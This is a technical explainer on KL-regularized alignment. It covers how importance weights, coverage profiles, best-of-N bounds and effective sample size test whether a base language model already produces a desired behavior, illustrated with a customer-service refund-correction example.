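# Testing whether a base language model covers a desired behavior before optimizing toward it

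## Base models, rewards and reweighting

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Developers who want particular behavior, such as correct solutions to equations or refusals of dangerous requests, usually start from a model that already writes fluent text, called the base model. They score its responses with a numerical reward and shift probability toward the ones that score well. To do this, they can sample many responses and keep the best one, give high-scoring samples more weight, or train the model with reinforcement learning. All of these methods work on what the base model already produces. The base model's coverage of the responses that optimization favors is the probability it gives them, and developers can test for coverage from samples before they optimize.

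Suppose a team wants a customer-service model to tell customers when their question rests on a mistake, for instance when they ask how to claim a refund that does not exist. The team has a base model and an automatic checker, which gives a response a reward of 1 if it corrects the mistake and 0 otherwise. The team samples 1,000 responses to one such question from the base model, and ten receive a reward of 1. The team must decide whether to start optimizing or to look for a better base model first.

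A small difference in that count can precede a large difference in the results of training. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained several models to produce one exact movie quotation, with a reward only for the full string. Qwen2-7B produced the quotation 3.52% of the time before reinforcement learning and 99.9% of the time after it. Qwen2-1.5B went from 0.31% to only 0.71%. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the models, never produced it, either in 10,000 samples before training or afterwards. At those starting rates, a sample of 1,000 responses would contain about 35 successes for Qwen2-7B, about three for Qwen2-1.5B and none for Qwen3-8B.

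Model size also differs across these cases, but it does not explain the pattern. Fine-tuning Qwen2-1.5B on examples that included the quotation raised its starting rate to 7.96%, and the same reinforcement learning then raised it to 92.5%. The team's 1% falls in the uncertain middle range, as does Qwen3-1.7B, which started at 0.48% and reached 10.0%. There is probably no universal threshold, since a longer run has more chances to produce a success (Qwen2-7B itself made no progress for about 40 training steps), and a reward that gives partial credit can change the outcome.

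### The objective and its optimum

The base model is a distribution π_ref(y|x), the probability of a complete response y given a prompt x. Language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. The reward r(x,y) assigns a number to each pair of prompt and response. In practice it is usually a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the desired behavior.

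Maximizing the average reward and nothing else has a bad solution. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or divide it among responses tied for first place. This would happen even with a perfect reward. The usual remedy is to charge a price for moving away from the base model:

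J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is any candidate distribution over responses. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as π concentrates on responses that the base model rarely produces. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a smaller β lets π move further from the base model. At β = 0, the base model drops out of the formula. (Some papers write λ for β, and others use β for its reciprocal.) According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the objective comes from control theory of the mid-2000s, and Ziegler and colleagues introduced it to language models in 2019.

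This objective has an exact solution, which takes a few lines to derive. Let Z(x) be the average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over responses drawn from the base model, and define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log Z(x) + β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Now put this expression into J(π). The π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

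J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proves the result this way, while *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. The last line also shows that any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*). For this reason, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends evaluating trained models by reward minus KL penalty.

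The optimum only reweights responses the base model can already produce, so a response with zero probability under π_ref keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Language models normally give every string some positive probability, so the practical problem is responses whose probability is very small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z(x) is at least 1, and no response can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under π_ref. At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so a response that starts at one in a trillion would still be rarer than one in 45 million.

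A developer may prefer to cap the KL divergence and maximize reward within that cap. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leads to the same family of solutions, one for each β. The formula for π* therefore limits the reward that any method can reach at a given KL divergence from the base model, including methods that never use a penalty.

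### Importance weights and weighted averages

An importance weight is the ratio of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability under the base model. With π* as the target, the base model's probability cancels:

w(x,y) = π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

For a given prompt, the weights of different responses differ only because their rewards differ. The team can therefore weight its 1,000 responses without training π*, sampling from it, or looking up the probabilities that the base model assigned to them.

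The constant Z(x) is harder to get at, because it is an average over all possible responses. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, calls its logarithm intractable and builds a training method that avoids it, since a training run with one response per prompt has nothing to estimate it from. The team has 1,000 responses to one prompt, and for most purposes it does not need the constant at all. It can divide each unnormalized weight by their sum:

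v_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β)

Z(x) would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. For any property f of a response, such as its reward, its length or whether it apologizes, the self-normalized average

Σ_i v_i f(y_i)

then estimates the average of f under the target policy. Z(x) differs from prompt to prompt, so with several prompts the team must normalize within each one and only then combine the results.

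This estimate is biased for any finite sample, but the bias vanishes as the sample grows. *Not All Prompts Are Equal* (2026) notes both facts when it uses the method to estimate the optimal policy's reward from a batch of sampled responses. Finite-sample guarantees are harder to prove because all the samples share a random denominator. In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) observe that sharp results usually need extra assumptions, such as bounded weights.

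For the team's ten successes and 990 failures the arithmetic is short:

| β | Weight of a success relative to a failure | Estimated success rate under the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The last column is also the share of the total weight that the ten successes carry. At β = 0.1 the estimate looks excellent, but any other estimate about the target policy, such as how polite its corrections are, depends almost entirely on ten responses. Effective sample size measures this loss of usable data. If the sample had contained no successes, all 1,000 weights would have been equal at every β, and every weighted average would have equaled the base model's average.

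Weighted averages of this kind can forecast how much optimization could raise the average reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the increase in average reward from π_ref to π* equals the covariance, under the base model, between the reward and the importance weight. This follows because the weights average 1 under the base model. They tested the resulting estimator on summaries of Reddit posts and on prompts written to elicit harmful answers. The estimate typically stabilized with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt. It stabilized more slowly at small β, where a few high-reward samples dominate the sum, and they list this among the limitations of their method. Their confidence bands come from the bootstrap, which resamples the responses already drawn, so the bands cannot account for a rare high-reward response that was never sampled.

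### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Best-of-N uses the same ingredients and computes no weights:

1. Draw N independent responses to the prompt from the base model.
2. Compute the reward of each one.
3. Return the response with the highest reward.

Best-of-N can only return a response that appears among its N draws, so it can make any response at most N times as likely as before. If the true success rate is 1%, best-of-100 returns a success about 63% of the time. If the best response has probability p, N must exceed roughly 1/p for best-of-N to find it reliably.

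The link between best-of-N and the optimal policy is clearest in a softer version. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, Verdun and colleagues (2025) replace the last step, choosing the top scorer, with a random draw in which response i has probability v_i, the normalized weight from above. As β goes to 0, the draw almost always picks the top scorer, so the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. With β fixed and N growing, the distribution of returned responses approaches π*. The KL divergence from π* to the soft best-of-N distribution is at most log(1 + CV²/N), where CV is the standard deviation of exp(r/β) under the base model divided by its mean.

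This bound depends on how often the base model succeeds. With a reward of 0 or 1, β = 0.1, N = 1,000 and a success rate of 1%, the bound is 0.09, so soft best-of-N is close to the optimum. With the same settings but a success rate of one in 22,000, the bound is 1.9 and the guarantee is nearly useless.

Phan and colleagues support the same point with an example in which the base model has only eight possible outputs, so everything can be computed exactly. They changed only which outputs earned the high rewards. π* stayed relatively close to the base model when these outputs were already likely under it, and moved much further away when they were rare. A bound that depends only on β, N and the range of the reward has the same value in all these cases.

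Reinforcement learning also samples responses and scores them, but it then updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The next batch of samples comes from the updated model, so responses that were rare at the start can become common enough to learn from.

In principle this training aims at π*, but Fan notes that common algorithms such as PPO and GRPO optimize substitutes that only approximate the penalized objective. The difference is visible in measurements by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, where best-of-N came close to the theoretical limit at every KL divergence they tried, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. At the largest divergence, best-of-N needed an N of almost 10,000. Calculations with π* are therefore a better guide to what selection can achieve than to what a particular training run will deliver.

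### Alignment as Bayesian inference

The formula for π* has the shape of Bayes' rule, in which a posterior is proportional to a prior times a likelihood. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and π* is the posterior, which is the base model updated to account for the reward. Korbak and colleagues centered their 2022 paper on this interpretation. When the reward is 0 or 1 and β is close to 0, π* is nearly the base model conditioned on success, which is the distribution the team would get by discarding every failed response.

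The two ways of optimizing match two established ways of computing a posterior. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty corresponds to variational inference, which searches among the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior. Drawing from the base model and discarding unacceptable responses is rejection sampling. Korbak and colleagues thought the main benefit of this Bayesian view was that it separates two possible failures. A developer can choose the wrong target, because the reward does not capture what people want, or choose a good target and approximate it badly. A coverage test addresses only the second failure.

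The analogy is limited because an ordinary likelihood is the probability of observed data, and here there are no such data. The developer also sets the strength of the evidence by choosing β. Fan therefore calls π* a generalized Bayes posterior and exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. A skeptic could go further and treat the penalty only as a way to keep training stable, without assuming that the base model's distribution is a sensible prior belief about good responses. On that view, a developer who wants varied responses should reward variety directly.

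Korbak and colleagues described their proposal as preliminary. It did not explain why reward in earlier experiments had risen roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since derived that relationship for the optimal policy in the special case of normally distributed rewards.

None of these objections affects the mathematics that a coverage test needs. When statisticians cannot sample from a posterior directly, they often sample from a convenient distribution and compute a weight for each sample, up to an unknown constant. They have developed checks for whether the weighted samples are a safe substitute for the posterior, and many of these checks need only the weights. The team can compute such a weight, exp(r/β), for each of its 1,000 responses.

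## What it means for a base model to cover a behavior

Whether a base model covers a behavior depends on the target policy. For example, a customer-service model may often correct a customer's mistake in one line but almost never go on to explain what the customer can do instead. That model covers a target policy that gives one-line corrections, but not one that also gives the explanation.

Researchers define coverage using several conditions of varying strictness. The weakest requires only that the desired responses have nonzero probability under the base model. The strictest limits how many times more likely any response can be under the target than under the base model. A base model can meet one condition and still fail the next stricter one.

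### Nonzero probability and success probability

The weakest condition is that the base model gives some probability to every response the target policy can produce:

π_ref(y|x) > 0 whenever π*(y|x) > 0

Practically every language model gives every behavior a nonzero probability, unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens. Even a model that picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 does so, although its chance of producing one particular 20-token correction is about 1 in 10^94.

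The success probability of a single sample is more useful. If G(x) is the set of responses to prompt x that count as successes, then

p(x) = Σ_{y ∈ G(x)} π_ref(y|x)

All N draws fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so best-of-N with a reliable checker succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Researchers call this quantity pass@N. A 95% chance of success requires N to be at least log(0.05)/log(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. If the true rate in the refund example is p = 0.01, the team needs 299 samples. At p = 0.001 it would need 2,995, and at one in a trillion it would need about 3 trillion. A base model with that last rate would pass the test of nonzero probability, but a server producing 1,000 responses per second would take about 95 years to draw that many samples.

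For a behavior that a response either has or lacks, p may be all a developer needs. But p ignores differences among successful responses, and sometimes the target policy depends on those differences.

### The coverage profile

Suppose the team comes to prefer corrections that also tell the customer about store credit. The base model produces a bare correction 1% of the time and a correction with store-credit advice one time in a million. The target policy splits its probability evenly between the two kinds. The success probability is still 1%, so 299 samples will probably include a correction. But they will almost certainly not include one with store-credit advice, and those corrections have half of the target policy's probability.

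The coverage profile registers the gap. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it as

Cov_N(π* ‖ π_ref) = P_{x∼μ, y∼π*(·|x)} [ π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≥ N ]

where μ is the distribution of prompts. In words, it is the share of the target's responses that the base model makes at least N times rarer, so a low value means good coverage. In the example, bare corrections are 50 times as likely under the target as under the base model, and corrections with the advice are 500,000 times as likely. (This treats all responses of one kind as having the same ratio.) Cov_1000 is therefore 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 until N passes 500,000.

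A good coverage profile guarantees a minimum success probability. Take the target's successes and set aside those that the base model makes at least N times rarer, which make up at most Cov_N. The base model gives each of the others more than 1/N of its target probability. If the target succeeds with probability s, it follows that

p ≥ (s − Cov_N)/N

With s = 0.9 and Cov_100 = 0.1, for example, p is at least 0.8%.

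Comparing whole responses can be too strict, because a model can solve an equation correctly by a different route than the target's. For such tasks, Chen and colleagues also define an answer-level profile, which compares the probabilities of the final answers regardless of the reasoning before them. This profile is never higher than the response-level profile and can be lower, so a gap in the response-level profile may not matter to a developer who cares only about answers.

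### The coverage coefficient and the uniform bound

The coverage coefficient is the average importance weight under the target policy:

C(x) = E_{y∼π*}[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = E_{y∼π_ref}[w(x,y)²]

C equals 1 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. C − 1 is called the χ²-divergence. If a share Cov_N of the target's responses have weights of N or more, they contribute at least N · Cov_N to the average, so Cov_N is at most C/N. For example, if C is 10, then Cov_1000 is at most 0.01.

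A small Cov_1000 does not guarantee a small C. Suppose the target puts 1% of its probability on responses that have a total probability of one in a trillion under the base model, and the base model readily produces the other 99%. Cov_1000 is only 0.01, and best-of-N would lose very little. But the rare responses have a weight of 10 billion, so they add 1% of that, or 100 million, to C.

For a target built from a reward, C has a simple form. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, show that

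C = E[exp(2r/β)] / E[exp(r/β)]²

with both averages taken over the base model's responses. They also prove that C rises as β falls, toward a limit of 1 divided by the base model's probability of giving a top-scoring response. For the team's original checker and a success rate of 1%, C is 1.03 at β = 1, 1.4 at β = 0.5, 36 at β = 0.2 and 99 at β = 0.1, and the limit is 100. The base model is the same in every case, but its coverage gets worse as the target moves away from it. C also determines, approximately, the effective sample size, since n samples are worth about n/C equally weighted ones.

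The strictest condition puts a limit on every importance weight:

C_∞(x) = max_y π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

An average cannot exceed a maximum, so C is at most C_∞, but it can be far smaller. Suppose the target and the base model nearly agree, except that one response has a probability of one in a million under the target and one in a trillion under the base model. Its weight, and therefore C_∞, is a million. But it adds only 1 to the average, and the other responses add about 1, so C is about 2.

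If C_∞ is finite, rejection sampling can produce exact samples from the target. The method, which John von Neumann described in 1951, draws a response from the base model and accepts it with probability w/C_∞. Accepted responses follow the target distribution exactly, and the probability that n draws are all rejected is at most exp(−n/C_∞).

For long responses, this bound is usually too large to be useful. If the target made each of 500 tokens just 10% more likely than the base model does, the weight of the whole response would be about 5 × 10^20. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) think a useful uniform bound is unlikely for reasonable targets unless rewards are binary, because current models write such long outputs.

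With a binary reward and β close to 0, the distinctions between these measures mostly disappear. Every success then has weight 1/p, so C and C_∞ both equal 1/p, and the coverage profile drops from 1 to 0 as N passes 1/p. A developer can then use only p for each prompt.

### Limits on any selection method

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, prove a limit on how much a rule for choosing among samples can make up for poor coverage. They consider any rule that picks one of n responses drawn from the base model, even a rule based on complete knowledge of the target policy, and ask how close the distribution of the chosen response can come to that policy.

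Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as before, and the same ceiling applies to every other rule and to any set A of responses: the chosen response lies in A with probability at most n · π_ref(A). If the target gives A more probability than that, the selection must fall short by the difference. The E_M-divergence adds up these differences for a budget of M draws:

E_M(π* ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y max(π*(y|x) − M · π_ref(y|x), 0)

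Block and Polyanskiy show that the total variation distance between the target and the distribution of the chosen response is at least E_n. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set. Suppose the team wants only corrections, the base model produces them 1% of the time, and the team draws 50 samples. Then E_50 = 1 − 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, so no rule for choosing among the samples can return a correction more than half the time. Best-of-50 returns one 39% of the time.

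Sriraman and Block point out that E_M is never larger than Cov_M. In this example, Cov_50 is 1 because every correction has a weight of 100, while E_50 takes into account the corrections that 50 draws might supply.

Block and Polyanskiy also work out how many draws are enough to come within a distance ε of the target. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, (C − 1)/ε draws suffice if one knows only C, and exp(KL/ε) if one knows only the KL divergence from the base model. For ε = 0.05, this gives about 2,000 draws when C = 100 and about 2 × 10^17 when the KL divergence is 2. Both counts are essentially the best possible for the worst pair of distributions, but a particular pair may need far fewer draws.

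Chen and colleagues turn from imitating the target to earning reward. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and prove two results about best-of-N:

- If Cov_M is at most 1/2 and N is at least 2M · log(1/ε), the average reward of best-of-N falls short of the target's by at most Cov_M + ε.
- For any base model, any target and any N of at least 2, there is a reward function for which the shortfall is at least half of Cov_{2N}.

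On this basis they call a good coverage profile both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N. The necessity claim is weaker than it sounds, because the proof uses a reward function that gives 1 to exactly those responses that the base model makes at least 2N times rarer, and 0 to all others. If a developer's reward function gives those responses the same score as other successes, the developer may lose nothing by missing them.

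### Coverage and the accuracy of the reward

So far the selection has used the correct reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study what happens when it uses a proxy reward r̂ that differs from the true reward r*. They measure the proxy's error on the base model's own responses:

ε² = E_{y∼π_ref}[(r̂(x,y) − r*(x,y))²]

Regret is the amount by which a method's average true reward falls short of the target's. Huang and colleagues prove that for any base model, any method that samples from it and scores the samples, and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a case with error at most ε² and coverage coefficient at most C in which

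regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²)

If the proxy's typical error is 0.05, this lower bound is 0.05 at C = 16, 0.125 at C = 100 and 0.25 at C = 400.

The square root comes from an average over the wrong distribution. The team checks the proxy on responses that the base model produces often, but optimization moves toward responses that it produces rarely. The proxy could be badly wrong there without much effect on ε². Rewriting the average error under the target as a weighted average under the base model, and then applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives

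E_{π*}|r̂ − r*| = E_{π_ref}[w · |r̂ − r*|] ≤ √(C · ε²)

Coverage therefore limits how far a proxy can mislead on the target's responses. The lower bound shows that no method can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case, and Huang and colleagues built a method that matches the bound up to a constant factor.

When the reward is perfect, ε is zero and the bound disappears, but poor coverage still increases the number of samples needed. Sriraman and Block prove that even with a perfect reward, in some cases with E_M = 0, any method needs on the order of M samples, up to logarithmic factors, to come close to the target.

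Good coverage does not make a reward accurate, either. Suppose the team's checker looks for the phrase "no refund". The base model uses that phrase in 10% of its responses, but only one response in 10,000 corrects the mistake. At small β, the coverage coefficient is 10 for the target the checker defines and 10,000 for the one the team intends. The regret bounds of Aminian and colleagues contain both coefficients for this reason. A coverage test run with the checker can measure only the coefficient of 10, and drawing more samples may make the chosen responses worse.

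Block, who co-wrote the paper with Huang, later questioned the choice of C in work with Sriraman. They call it "somewhat ad hoc" because C enters the analysis only through the use of squared error for the proxy. Multiplying a proxy reward by ten changes its squared error but doesn't change any best-of-N choice. They instead measure how often the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two base-model responses is better, and they judge a method by how often its output beats a response from the base model. If the proxy and the true reward disagree at rate ε, the unavoidable loss is on the order of the minimum of M · ε + E_M over all M, and well-tuned best-of-N achieves this up to a logarithmic factor.

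Their argument is convincing for rewards learned from human comparisons, where the numerical scale means little. For a score with a real unit, such as the share of tests a program passes, squared error remains reasonable. In both analyses, the loss grows as the target's responses become rarer under the base model.

### Coverage, cross-entropy and average quality

A standard measure of a base model is its cross-entropy on held-out text, the average of −log π_ref(y|x) over real examples. Next-token training minimizes cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence from the distribution that generated the text to the model, plus a constant that does not depend on the model. If low cross-entropy implied good coverage, developers would not need a separate test.

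Chen and colleagues examine this question with the distribution behind the text in the role of the target policy. They prove that for N greater than e,

Cov_N(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_ref) / log(N/e)

The KL divergence is the average log-weight under the target, while Cov_N is the share of the target's responses whose log-weight is at least log N. A small average limits how many responses can have high log-weights, which is why the inequality holds. The bound is nearly tight for some pairs of distributions and very loose for others. In the refund example with β close to 0, the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6, which gives an upper bound of 0.78 on Cov_1000, although its actual value is 0.

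The KL divergence can be infinite even when coverage is good. Suppose a certain kind of response makes up 0.1% of the target but is absent from the training data, and a simple model that copies observed frequencies gives it probability zero. This one gap makes the KL divergence infinite, but Cov_N is at most 0.001 for every N above about 1, so best-of-N loses almost nothing.

KL divergence and the coverage profile differ more for longer responses, because the KL divergence of a response is a sum over its tokens. Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. At the end of training, the KL divergence increased in proportion to path length, but the coverage profile did not change with length. They had included a small fraction of graphs too hard for the model to learn. Each hard graph can add more to the KL divergence as paths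 get longer, but it still counts only once in the coverage profile. More generally, their main theorem shows that if the family of models under training contains the true distribution, the bound on Cov_N after training does not explicitly depend on response length.

Cross-entropy can also improve while coverage gets worse. Imagine prompts of two kinds that a model cannot tell apart. The right answer is A for 90% of them and B for the rest. Early in training the model gives each answer half the time, and later it gives A 90% of the time:

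| | A on 50% of draws | A on 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the right answers | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Success with one sample | 50% | 82% |
| Cov_10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Success with best-of-10 | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The later model has a lower cross-entropy and a much better average answer, but it is the worse starting point for best-of-10. It improved on the common prompts by reducing the probability of the right answer on the rare prompts to a tenth of the target's.

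Chen and colleagues produced this effect in a real training run. Each prompt was a graph with eight intermediate layers of four nodes. Two of those layers offered a choice between an even-numbered and an odd-numbered node, so four paths were valid. In one class of training graphs, the example path took the node whose parity (even or odd) matched that of the layer's number, and in a second class it took the opposite node. The prompt revealed which rule applied, but only through a calculation over half of the graph's nodes, which the model could not learn. They first trained the model on an equal mixture of these two classes and a third, in which the example path was a random valid one. They then trained it for 50,000 steps on a mixture of 90% first-class and 10% second-class graphs.

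During the second phase, the KL divergence fell steadily. The coverage profile improved at first, then deteriorated as the model lost coverage of the less common class. Across checkpoints, KL divergence and coverage predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. The checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence did not have the best pass@N.

The researchers designed this task to bring out the conflict and used a small model, so the experiment shows that the reversal can happen but not how common it is in large language models. They do cite earlier work by another group in which pass@N fell as training continued.

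A model's coverage of its training text matters for a later task only if the text contains good responses. Chen and colleagues use a chain rule to relate coverage of the text to performance on the task. If the distribution behind the text gives a correct response 10% of the time, and the model's Cov_{N/10} relative to that distribution is ε, then best-of-N loses about 10ε on the task.

### Which of these quantities a team can estimate

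In the graph experiment, Chen and colleagues could calculate coverage because they wrote the rules that generated the paths. They warn that in general nobody can estimate the coverage profile relative to real text. The formula needs π*(y|x), the probability of each response under the distribution behind the text, and a dataset records which responses occurred but not how probable they were. KL divergence has the same problem. Distillation is an exception, because the developer can look up the probabilities assigned by the teacher model.

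Coverage is easier to compare between models than to measure for one model. To choose among several saved versions of a model, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament on held-out examples. For each pair of versions, the developer finds the share of examples to which one version gives at least N times the probability that the other does. Each version's score is the largest share on which any rival beats it by this margin, and the version with the lowest score wins. In the graph experiment, the tournament picked versions with better pass@N than choosing by lowest KL divergence did, but it cannot reveal a gap in coverage that all the versions share.

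The team with the refund question has one advantage, because it can estimate the importance weights from its rewards alone. But with n samples, no estimated weight can exceed n. The estimated weight of response i is n · v_i, where v_i is its share of the total weight, and no share exceeds 1. From 1,000 responses, the team will therefore estimate Cov_N as zero for every N above 1,000, whatever the true value is.

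### Averages over prompts

Most developers care about many prompts. Chen and colleagues' coverage profile averages over all of them, so it can hide prompts that have no coverage.

Suppose a target policy always succeeds, and we compare two base models against it. On 90% of prompts, model A succeeds half the time and gives each of the target's responses half the probability the target does, so each has a weight of 2. On the other 10% of prompts, model A succeeds one time in a billion, and the weights are a billion. On every prompt, model B gives 90% of the target's responses half the probability the target does, and gives the remaining 10% a billionth of it.

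| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success with one sample | 45% | 45% |
| Cov_1000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average C | about 100 million | about 100 million |
| Success with best-of-10 | 89.9% | 99.7% |
| Success with best-of-1,000 | 90.0% | over 99.9% |

Every averaged measure of coverage is the same for the two models, but best-of-N works on all of model B's prompts because the base model readily produces successes on each one. On a tenth of model A's prompts, best-of-N almost never works, and raising N from 10 to 1,000 makes practically no difference. A team can tell which case it is in by computing p or Cov_N separately for each prompt. If it has model A, it needs a better base model for the failing prompts.

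## Effective sample size

The coverage coefficient C is an average over all the responses a base model could give, and a team only ever has a sample of them. The refund team has 1,000 responses to one prompt and a weight for each. The most common way to turn such weights into a measure of coverage is the effective sample size (ESS):

ESS = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

Z(x) cancels in this formula as it does in the weighted averages, so the team can use exp(r_i/β) as w_i. With the normalized weights v_i, the formula becomes 1/Σ_i v_i². ESS is n when all n weights are equal and 1 when a single response has all the weight.

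### Where the formula comes from

If the weights v_i are fixed and the values f(y_i) are independent, each with variance σ², then the weighted average Σ_i v_i f(y_i) has variance σ² Σ_i v_i², which is σ²/ESS. A plain average of m such values has variance σ²/m, so the weighted average is as precise as a plain average of ESS values. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, take this argument from a textbook by Art Owen and call it far from realistic for importance sampling, where the weights are random and depend on the same responses that determine the values f(y_i).

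Kong gave a fuller derivation in a 1992 technical report. It compares two ways of estimating I, the average of f under the target policy. One is a plain average over n responses from the target, and the other is the self-normalized average over n responses from the base model. Kong defined the effective sample size as

n · Var(plain average) / Var(self-normalized average)

This ratio depends on f, and computing it would take the very samples from the target that the team lacks. Elvira and colleagues reconstruct the path from the ratio to the usual formula. In outline:

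1. Ignore the bias of the self-normalized average and consider only its variance.
2. Approximate that variance with a Taylor expansion. The result is E_{π*}[w · (f − I)²] / n.
3. Assume that, under the target, the weight w is uncorrelated with (f − I)². The expectation then splits into E_{π*}[w] · Var_{π*}(f), which is C · Var_{π*}(f), and Kong's ratio becomes n/C.
4. Replace C with its estimate from the sample, n Σw²/(Σw)². This gives the formula.

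The bias in step 1 can be large for small samples. Step 3 is the most drastic because it removes f from the result. Kong, Liu and Wong acknowledged in 1994 that the discarded term is not necessarily small, but they liked having a formula that did not involve f. Elvira and colleagues found no published derivation for step 4, only a 2010 blog post by Robert.

### The limit of ESS/n

For a large sample, ESS/n is an estimate of 1/C. To see this, divide the top and bottom of the formula by n²:

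ESS/n = (average of w_i)² / (average of w_i²)

By the law of large numbers, the average weight tends to 1, its expected value under the base model, and the average squared weight tends to E_{π_ref}[w²], which is C. The ratio therefore tends to 1/C.

This argument, which also appears in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020), requires C to be finite. Rewards between 0 and 1 keep C finite for any β above zero, but a finite C is a weak assurance. *Everything I Know About Importance Sampling* (Simpson, Vehtari and colleagues) describes a 100-dimensional example in which the weights are bounded but the largest is still about 1.4 million times the average.

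C also limits the error of weighted averages. For any f with values between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the self-normalized average is at most 4C/n, a bound Sanz-Alonso and Wang restate from Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*. A team could use this bound to choose n if it knew C, but estimating C from its own sample relies on that sample containing the responses that make C large.

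### Pass/fail rewards

The refund team has ten successes and 990 failures. Suppose it sets β to about 0.22, so that each success weighs 100 times as much as a failure. Then

ESS = (10 · 100 + 990)² / (10 · 100² + 990) = 1,990² / 100,990 ≈ 39

The 1,000 samples are worth about 39. The ten successes hold half of the total weight, and the 990 failures share the other half.

With k successes among n samples and a weight ratio of R, the general formula is

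ESS = (kR + n − k)² / (kR² + n − k)

As R grows without limit, the failures have a negligible effect and ESS falls toward k, which is 10 here. At β = 0.1, where R is about 22,000, ESS is 10.1. So when optimization is strong, ESS is approximately the number of successes and is no more reliable than that count. Another 1,000 samples from the same base model could easily contain seven or thirteen successes.

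When optimization is weaker, ESS can fall as the number of successes rises. At R = 100, ESS is 1,000 for a sample with no successes, 110 for a sample with one, and 39 for a sample with ten.

### Normally distributed rewards

Many rewards are continuous scores. Suppose the rewards of the base model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Reweighting by exp(r/β) moves this distribution upward without changing its shape: under the target, rewards have mean m + s²/β and the same standard deviation. Standard formulas for the normal distribution then give

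KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = s²/(2β²)

C = exp(s²/β²), so ESS/n tends to exp(−s²/β²)

Everything depends on s/β, which is also the number of standard deviations by which optimization raises the average reward.

| s/β | exp(KL) | C (draws per effective sample) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 3 | 90 | 8,103 |
| 4 | 2,981 | 8.9 million |

At s/β = 3, the ESS rule implies that a team needs about 8,100 draws for each effective sample, while exp(KL) is only 90. The larger number is C, the ordinary average of the importance weight under the target. KL is the average log-weight, so exp(KL) is the geometric average. In this example the geometric average is also the median, so half of the target's responses have weights below 90. The ordinary average is far higher because a small share of the target's responses have very large weights.

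Very rare responses account for most of C. At s/β = 3, the largest contributions come from rewards around six standard deviations above the base model's mean, and only about one base response in a billion scores that high. It is unclear whether a team should care about responses this rare.

### How many samples importance sampling needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that roughly exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates, where KL is the divergence KL(target ‖ base), provided that the log-weight of a response drawn from the target is usually close to its average.

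One half of the result concerns larger samples. If n = exp(KL + t) and the normalizing constant is known, the expected error of the weighted average of f is at most

‖f‖ · (e^{−t/4} + 2√P(log w > KL + t/2))

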